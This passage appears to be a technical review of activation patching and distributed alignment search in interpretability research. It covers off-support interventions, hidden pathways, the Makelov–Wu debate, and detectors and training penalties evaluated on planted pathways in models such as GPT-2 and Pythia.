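Training leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts 𝒜 by gradient descent. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives a higher probability to the answer that the high-level model gives when its variable takes the donor's value. The test score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of new interventions on which the network's answer matches the high-level model's. With 170 matches in 200 tests, IIA is 85%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in both models.

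The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables, whether two objects are equal and lexical entailment. The entailment subspace consisted of smaller representations of word identity, so the perfect score did not reveal its internal structure. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a variant called Boundless DAS that also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

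Neither the cross-entropy objective nor IIA measures whether a natural input could produce the patched state, so a direction that produces the right answers through an unnatural state scores as well as one that produces them through a natural state.

### How far common interventions move the activations

Grant and colleagues measured this for three interventions. The first added a mean-difference vector at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in 100 contexts and at four token positions. The second passed activations from layer 25 of the same model through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The third was Boundless DAS in the published Alpaca setting.

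For each method, they compared the altered activations with the natural activations that the intervention was supposed to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing up the points in two sets. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations. All three methods produced larger distances than the baseline, including the autoencoder, even though its reconstruction was not meant to change anything.

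A large distance does not show that an intervention was misleading, because the difference may lie in directions that have no effect on later layers. When Grant and colleagues added a mild penalty on divergence to the training of Boundless DAS, the distance fell while IIA stayed the same, so a high IIA does not show that the distance is small.

### Divergence that later layers ignore

Suppose the next operation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. If a patch adds an unnatural component u with Wu = 0, then W(h + u) = Wh, and the rest of the network computes the same result as it would without u. Such vectors form the null space of W. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless, and extend the idea to any later computation whose output does not change when u is added.

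Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only coarse information about a variable. Suppose two variables rise and fall together on natural inputs, giving pairs such as (5, 5) and (1, 1), and later layers use only the sign of the second. Copying the second variable from the (1, 1) run into the (5, 5) run gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally. The sign is still positive, so the output does not change, and the new pair is not evidence against the claim that the two variables are separate.

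The same divergence may matter for a more detailed claim, because a component u can change the individual products inside Wu even though they sum to zero, or change an intermediate layer whose effect a later layer cancels. Some experiments leave the support on purpose, since testing whether the network ignores a direction requires moving the activation along it.

### A decision that flips through a silent unit

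The harmful cases, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, involve a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Their example is a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
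- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and outputs class A if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural inputs. The average A input is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B input is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference patch from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
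| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch flips both decisions to A, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would count two successes. In case 2, the flip goes through unit 1, which is also active on a natural A input. In case 1, it goes only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. Unit 3 becomes active here because it subtracts the fourth value, −0.5, and so gains 0.5.

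Grant and colleagues suggest confirming the diagnosis by moving the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural A inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The decision then no longer flips, and they conclude that divergence drove the original effect. But both patched states move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so the effect also disappears in case 2, even though that case used no hidden unit. The hull approximates the support poorly because the average of two natural A states is not an A state in this network. Checking which units are active distinguishes the two cases.

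### Effects that appear only in another context

A patch can also look successful on the tested prompts and fail elsewhere. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a class C and a context value k, which enters the network separately from the patched layer. The new scores are

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + k − 1

The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the class listed first.

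| Input | Scores for A, B, C when k = 0 | Decision | Scores for A, B, C when k = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25, 0.25, −1 | A | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0.25, −1 | B | 0, 0.25, 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 | A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | C |

With k at 0, the patched input gives the same decision as a natural A input. With k at 1, it gives C, which neither the original input nor the state it was meant to imitate would give. Unit 3 has an activity of 0.5 at both values of k and adds to the scores of both A and C, and C overtakes A once k passes 0.75. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, so they recommend testing several and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

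How much a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim. A patch that works through unit 3 is enough for an engineer who only wants the network to answer A on a fixed set of prompts. It is no evidence for a researcher's claim that the network normally reaches A this way. The pathway matters to an intermediate degree for a claim that the patch will work in new contexts, because that claim can be tested without knowing the pathway, but only in the contexts that someone tries.

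### A direction made from two ineffective ones

Mean-difference vectors at least come from natural activations. A search for the most effective direction can create a pathway that natural inputs don't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Patching along a direction changes the answer only if the two runs differ along it and moving along it affects the output. A single direction can get these two properties from different components. One is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the target variable but nothing downstream uses it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but has the same value on all natural inputs.

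Their toy network copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows the effect of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What the patch copies | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
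| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The whole layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The runs differ by 4/√2 along the combined direction. The patch adds 4/√2 times this direction, or (2, 2, 0), which moves h₂ from 0 to 2. The output becomes 5 although h₃ still has its original value. Copying both h₁ and h₂ in full does not change the output, because h₂ stays at its natural value of 0.

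The misleading patch and the good one both create states that no natural input produces, so this property does not distinguish them. Natural states have the form (x, 0, x), but the misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), and the good patch, which copies h₃ alone, gives (1, 0, 5). Both states differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only by vectors that the output ignores, so by the null-space criterion both are harmless to a claim about the layer as a whole. The difference between the patches matters only for a claim about which unit carries x.

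### The MLP between two sets of heads

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10, which use it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had shown no significant role in the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position among this MLP's 3,072 neurons, and another in the residual stream just after it.

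The MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected from the output. The researchers therefore removed the disconnected part of the learned direction and patched along the rest. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so for directions there, they removed the part that doesn't affect the Name Movers' queries. They measured how much patching reduced the logit difference, as a fraction of its original value, and tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

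| What the patch copies | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

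Copying the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right name, while copying one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself was removed. Removing the corresponding part of the residual-stream direction reduced its effect only a little. The residual-stream direction was also close to the one to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors).

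DAS found an even more effective direction with random matrices in place of the MLP's weights. This suggests that the MLP's location matters more than what it learned. Any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream probably has one direction that detects the signal and another that writes to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions to be common, and recommend searching in the residual stream instead.

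They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. A closely related change to the MLP's weights has the same effect as such a patch. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

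### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks really distribute information, and they argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because good directions can also fail it.

Their example is h₃ in the toy network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This loses 80% of the effect, so h₃ would be illusory by that standard.

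This result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation did rescale, but they expected this to make the loss larger. In the toy network, the test still fails after rescaling because the misleading direction also keeps its full effect. With only one output, the useful part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1), so the test cannot distinguish between any two directions that have a useful part. The example is therefore weak evidence about an MLP with 768 outputs.

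Their argument about coordinates is stronger. Rotating the toy network's hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes an axis gives three new units that contribute x, −x and x to the output. The supposedly misleading direction now carries the signal, and the other two contributions cancel. The network's behaviour on natural inputs gives no reason to prefer either description. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but answer that a transformer has meaningful boundaries between its components. A rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's neurons with activations from other components, which often have different functions.

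The two groups also disagree about whether the IOI effect is large enough to need explaining. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and treat this as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model's behaviour is practically the same.

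But that example starts from a tiny logit difference. In the IOI experiment the average difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Several components share the position signal, and Makelov and colleagues reason that three effects of this size would reliably change the answer. Counting flipped answers would miss a component that contributes substantially to a joint effect.

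The criticism is more damaging for factual recall. The DAS direction there was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return one particular answer. That makes it weak evidence about how the model stores facts. The IOI directions do not have this problem.

The layer-8 MLP may contain no position signal that matters, or it may contain two signals that cancel. In either case, copying its whole activation would do little. Makelov and colleagues consider near-perfect cancellation unlikely, especially given the result with random weights, but they acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule it out for any particular MLP.

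### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the IOI results, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen without a dormant pathway. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

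effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole.

Copying a part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If the rule held exactly, the effect would be −17.1% for copying the rest of the residual stream and −54.7% for copying the rest of the MLP activation.

An objective such as cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training selects directions whose effects are normally opposed by other components of the state, which the patch doesn't copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the final state before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single DAS direction had 3.0 times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. In tests covering fourteen models, training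 DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead reduced the learned effect to near that level.

Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most sites, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. Most of this excess came through changes in attention. A larger effect therefore doesn't show that a direction isolates a variable better, and comparing it with a whole-state patch at the same site takes little effort. IIA can hide the excess, because a stronger intervention cannot flip an answer that the whole-state patch already flips. The comparison cannot settle the dispute about the MLP, because a whole-state patch would also have no effect if two signals cancelled each other out.

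Another approach is to choose subspaces without considering their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces with low mutual information, which means that the activation in one reveals little about the activation in another. If they were fully independent, their values could be recombined freely without leaving the support. The paper argues that this criterion rules out the misleading direction, which depends strongly on the rest of the activation. In the toy network, however, it would also rule out h₃, because h₃ always equals h₁.

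## How well off-support diagnostics work

Most checks for an off-support state measure how far the patched activation lies from a sample of natural ones. Four distances are common:

- **Nearest neighbour:** the distance to the closest natural activation in the sample.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the natural activations. It measures a deviation in units of the natural spread in its direction.
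- **Local PCA residual:** principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which nearby natural activations vary most. The residual is the part of the patched activation's offset from them that lies outside these directions.
- **Earth mover's distance:** a measure of how far apart two whole sets of activations are, so it cannot flag a single patch.

These measures can disagree. Suppose natural activations have a mean of (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. In Euclidean distance, the state (6, 0) is three times as far from the mean as (0, 2), but its Mahalanobis distance is 2, compared with 4 for (0, 2). If the local PCA keeps only the first axis, the residual is 0 at both (6, 0) and (60, 0), so it misses an edit that goes too far in a natural direction.

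### Natural activations are also far from the mean

In one dimension, only about 5% of points from a Gaussian distribution have a Mahalanobis distance (D) above 2. In d dimensions, each independent direction adds 1 to D² on average, so the mean of D² is d. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so natural activations typically have a distance near √768, or about 28. If the activations were Gaussian, 95% of them would have distances between 26.3 and 29.1, and a distance of 2 would be far below that range.

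The experimenter also has to set the threshold using different activations from those used to estimate μ and Σ. When μ and Σ are estimated from 1,536 Gaussian activations in 768 dimensions, those activations have a typical distance of 28, but new activations from the same distribution have a typical distance of about 39, because the estimated covariance partly fits the noise in its own sample. A threshold just above 28 would flag almost every new natural activation. A better threshold would be the 99th percentile of the distances of held-out natural activations, for example, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% on similar prompts.

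*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score replies when developers train a language model on human preferences. By default, its patching tool flags any activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. The two reward models in the paper have 4,096 dimensions. With a well-estimated covariance, natural activations in that many dimensions would have a distance near 64, so the default would flag practically every activation, patched or not.

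The tool then labels a flagged patch "harmless" if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in reward between two replies, and "pernicious" otherwise. The tool's reliability score is one minus the share of components labelled pernicious. If the tool flags every patch, the labels depend only on the size of the effect, so the score would be low whenever many components matter. Users can set a different threshold, but they need held-out activations to choose one.

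Distances between sets should also be compared with a baseline. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 0.22 between two samples of natural activations and 1.99 between natural activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.60 and 6.91. A distance of 2 is therefore about nine times the natural baseline in the smaller model but below the baseline in the larger one.

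### A cosine similarity of 0.9984

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gender bias in models that answer questions about images. The researchers asked a model whether a photo showed, for example, a male nurse, then reversed the gender in the question. In the reversed run, they replaced a layer's activations with a blend of 40% from the original run and 60% from the reversed run. They report a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984 and a KL divergence below 0.15, and conclude that the blended state stays on the manifold, the region of natural states.

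These figures don't establish that. Suppose the natural states are (100, 1) for one gender and (100, −1) for the other. The blend would be (100, −0.2), whose second value never occurs naturally, yet its cosine similarity with (100, −1) is above 0.9999. Even the two natural states have a similarity of 0.9998. The criterion would accept every blend in this example because the large first value, which carries no information about gender, dominates the cosine. It would be useful to compare the reported figures with the similarity between unedited activations from different prompts with the same gender.

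The KL limit is also fairly loose. If it applies to the model's answers, it would allow the probability of "yes" to rise from 50% to 75%, a divergence of 0.14. Even a small change in the output would not show that the state is natural, because an unnatural component may have no effect on later layers.

However close a state is to natural activations, its closeness does not prove that some prompt produces it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector at every token position, even a very short one, almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as effects of forced replacement, not as evidence of how the bias arises naturally.

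### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches worked through a hidden pathway, so there is no ground truth for scoring a detector. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four trained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet") and gendered pronouns ("The king from Paris said that").

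Each planted unit reads the normalised input x of an MLP a few layers after the patched site, at the final token. Its activity is

a = ReLU(u · x − b),

where u is a fixed direction and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. Suppose that this largest value is 4.0, the standard deviation is 1.0 and b is 4.5. The unit is then silent on every benchmark prompt, but a patch that raises u · x to 5.5 gives it an activity of 1.0. In most configurations, Liu and Chen set the strength so that an overshoot of one standard deviation moves the logit difference by about 3.

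Every configuration had 24 such units. Half of them read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch could activate them by going too far in a natural direction. The rest read directions with hardly any natural variation. The pathways came in four families, which differ in where the units write:

- **Silent:** new units write directly to the output.
- **Hijack:** the units drive one existing MLP neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
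- **Distributed:** the units spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units spread a stronger drive over 128 neurons, but clipping keeps each neuron within its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

The first three families can be detected by checking units one at a time, because at least one unit has a value it rarely or never has on natural prompts.

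Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the planted pathways on and off to find out which interventions depended on them. They called an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supplied more than half of its logit difference. They called it a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on and the other answer with them off. For example, an intervention whose logit difference drops from 2.0 to 0.5 when the pathways are turned off is pathway-dominated, but it still produces the intended answer. If the difference drops to −0.5, the intervention is also a wrong-mechanism success.

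The interventions included full patches, mean-difference vectors at up to five times their natural length, and several versions of DAS. Many were deliberately excessive, so the benchmark tests detectors but does not estimate how often ordinary patches go wrong.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity after the patched site. It works as follows:

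1. Run natural prompts and sort them by the answer the model gives. For each later MLP neuron at the final token, record the range from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile for each answer.
2. Run the intervention and record its answer and logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron into its natural range for that answer. Apply the limits layer by layer, so that each layer receives the already limited output of the layers before it. Record the new logit difference, LD_clamped.
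4. Divide the loss by a typical natural logit difference:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on natural prompts|.

If the logit difference is 2.5 in the patched run and 0.4 in the clamped run, and its median on natural prompts is 3.0, then HPC is (2.5 − 0.4)/3.0 = 0.7. An unnatural component that has no effect on later layers leaves these neurons unchanged and adds nothing to the score.

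This version is called range clamping. A stricter version limits only neurons that are almost never active on natural prompts with the same answer. Another version, called local projection, first replaces each layer's activations with the closest point in the local PCA subspace of 30 natural neighbours and then applies the limits. It can therefore change an unnatural combination of values even if each value is ordinary on its own.

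The limits also affect some natural runs, because each neuron's activation falls outside its recorded range on 0.2% of the prompts. After an early patch in GPT-2 small, there might be seven later layers of 3,072 neurons each, and clamping them would alter about 43 neurons in a typical unpatched run. Clamping unpatched, held-out prompts would show how much of a score comes from altering these natural activations. Liu and Chen instead estimated the ranges on the same prompts they used for the interventions, and they note that a held-out set would be a stricter reference.

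### How the detectors scored

The most important comparison covers only successful interventions, because those are what a researcher would report. The table gives each detector's AUROC for distinguishing successes that used the wrong mechanism from genuine ones (chance is 0.5). Ranges cover the three families visible in single units.

| Model and task | Local PCA residual, visible pathways | Range clamping, visible pathways | Range clamping, in-range pathways | Local projection, in-range pathways |
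|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
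| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same results as the local PCA residual. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all four families, which is worse than chance. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

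Reversing the score would not fix this. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and tried to detect pathway-dominated ones, the same distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Overall, larger distances went with more reliance on the pathways, but this relationship often reversed among successful interventions. A distance that works well on a mixed set of interventions may mislead a researcher who examines only the successful ones.

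Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a more functional test. The test removes the natural part of a patched activation, adds the remainder to natural activations from other prompts, and measures how much the output changes. In a small synthetic network, it flagged only 4% of harmless edits at a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful ones, while the site distances flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless edits. But in the language models, the test's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

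Range clamping did much better on visible pathways, scoring 0.82 to 1.00. Part of this success is built in, because the natural range of a silent unit is exactly zero. Clamping therefore switches the unit off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the right answer, so Liu and Chen treat these families as a sanity check. Measuring how unusual the later activations were, without clamping them, gave lower scores of 0.57 to 0.94, so testing whether the answer depends on the unusual activity adds information.

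Range clamping can also rank successful interventions in the wrong order, because HPC measures how much clamping reduces the logit difference, not whether it changes the answer. An intervention whose logit difference falls from 5 to 2 has a higher HPC than one whose logit difference falls from 1 to −1, although only the second gives a different answer after clamping. Also checking the sign of the clamped logit difference would separate these cases.

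The scores are not precise to two decimal places. They are averages over configurations, and pooling the interventions lowered range clamping's scores for visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

In-range pathways are the harder and more informative test. As expected, range clamping was weak on most of them, because no single neuron has an unusual value. Local projection helped in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than chance, though only 6 of 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

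### What DAS does when a hidden pathway exists

DAS chooses its direction by gradient descent on the answer, so it may find a planted pathway more easily than the model's own mechanism. To test this, Liu and Chen trained DAS on the model with the planted pathways. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions in which the site's activations vary most, or the direction DAS had learned on the original model. If those directions carry the genuine signal, the restricted version can succeed only by using other directions.

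| Model | DAS successes dominated by pathways, gender | DAS successes dominated by pathways, agreement | Success rate of restricted DAS, gender | Restricted successes dominated by pathways, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

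These ranges cover the three visible families. In Qwen2.5-7B, restricted DAS succeeded in only 6 or 7 of the 24 configurations per family. In-range pathways dominated a much smaller share of DAS's successes, 6% to 25% on the gender task.

A direction can therefore have high interchange intervention accuracy even if it works almost entirely through a pathway the model never uses. The contrast between tasks suggests that the outcome depends on which pathway is easier. On the agreement task, where GPT-2 has a strong natural signal, DAS mostly did not use the planted units.

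Even DAS trained on the original model could activate the pathways once Liu and Chen scaled its edits by factors of up to 4. In the Pythia models, visible pathways then dominated 39% to 63% of its successes on gender. A direction learned without any hidden pathway can still produce a misleading result if the edit is too large.

These results support Makelov and colleagues' warning that an optimiser will use a hidden pathway if one is available. They do not settle the dispute with Wu and colleagues over how often training produces such pathways, because Liu and Chen inserted the pathways themselves and chose their strength.

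### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied range clamping to the same four models without planted pathways. An HPC above 1 means that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For full patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions had an HPC above 1 on any task in any model.

Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, it still had success rates of 24% to 33% on three tasks with only the strongest direction of variation and the learned DAS direction excluded. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The genuine signal probably extends over many directions, so excluding two of them does not remove it.

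Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1. All came from patches at the final token after layer 20, where full patches and mean-difference vectors produced no such cases. The stricter form of clamping did not flag them, so they involved neurons that are normally active but were driven outside their usual range.

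Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. The interventions had larger logit differences than full patches at the same site, and their local PCA residuals were 2.5 to 7 times as large. The interventions could have only activated the normal mechanism too strongly. For example, if the natural logit difference is 3 and an excessive edit produces 10, clamping might reduce it to 4. HPC would then be 2, although the clamped network still gives the same answer. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which would distort the score.

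### What a clean result leaves open

When a detector finds nothing, a positive control is needed to show that it could have found something. In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single units, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range.

Because of this difference, the zero count in Pythia-6.9B is much stronger evidence against visible pathways than against in-range ones. If the 2,232 successes were independent, zero detections would put a 95% upper bound of about 0.13% on the share that the test flags. If the test detects 90% of visible pathways, at most 0.15% of the successes could have depended on one. In the control for in-range pathways in the same model, the test caught 1 of 346 cases on gender and none of 836 on agreement. If it detects only 1 in 346, nearly half of the successes could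 have used such a pathway without the test flagging any. The true bounds are weaker because many interventions share prompts.

The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models it covers only every second layer after the site. It could miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token position. The result is good evidence that common patches on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons with extreme values, but it is almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

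### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

An alternative to detecting off-support states is to avoid creating them. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of all the variables, which gives a target vector h_target. The loss for a patched activation ĥ is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_target‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_target),

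and DAS minimises ε × L_CL plus its usual loss, where ε sets the strength of the penalty. This is the mild penalty that reduced divergence in the Alpaca experiment.

A second version applies the loss only within the subspaces that DAS assigns to the variables, and uses it in place of the usual loss. In a synthetic task, this reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on groups of classes that Grant and colleagues had left out of training. Across 30 runs, lower divergence in training correlated with higher accuracy on those classes (R² = 0.73). This suggests that the penalty can improve generalisation, but the evidence comes only from small networks with known variables.

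The method needs natural examples with the intended combination of values, which may be rare or absent. Averaging them can also produce a poor target. In the small ReLU network, for example, the average of the two natural A inputs is not an A state. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out an active hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's results support this, since many of their interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were already unusually close to natural activations.

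Liu and Chen penalized the later layers instead, adding a term to the DAS loss that grows as later MLP activations move away from the PCA subspace of natural runs with the intended answer. On GPT-2's gender task, this reduced the share of successes dominated by visible pathways from 98.5–100% to about 4.5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could find the model's own mechanism once the loss penalized the shortcut.

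The penalty lowered restricted DAS's success rate, in one family from 66% to 17%, but pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes. If the search cannot use the genuine signal, a penalty makes false successes rarer but does not make the remaining successes trustworthy. The experiment also did not test the penalty on the hardest problem, in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS did not rely on them in the matching runs even without the penalty. Liu and Chen tried the method only on GPT-2 small, with patches at one layer.

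### Projecting a patched state back

Luo and colleagues take a more general approach that needs no labels for the variables. They trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on 1 billion residual-stream activations from web text. To correct an edited activation, they first standardise it and mix it with random noise:

z = (1 − t) × edited activation + t × noise.

At t = 0.5, the mixture is half activation and half noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps, which moves the activation towards states common in its training data.

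The model imitates natural activations fairly well. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, activations that its largest version generated from pure noise had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from natural ones, compared with the baseline of 0.22. Passing unedited activations through the procedure raised the 8-billion-parameter language model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. With the correction, steered text also expressed the intended concept or personality more strongly at the same level of fluency.

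Luo and colleagues often used steering vectors at least as long as the activation itself, and the correction helped most with such large edits. A patch between two matched prompts may be much smaller. At t = 0.5, an edit one standard deviation long shrinks to half a standard deviation, the same size as the noise added in its direction. Denoising could then remove part of the edit along with its unnatural side effects, so the experimenter would have to measure the target variable again after the projection.

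The diffusion model also processes each token position separately. If a patch puts a "queen" vector at one position and leaves traces of "king" at others, each vector may look natural alone, and the projection cannot correct the mismatch between them. The projection doesn't use the intended class either, so it could move a patched state towards a common state with the wrong gender.

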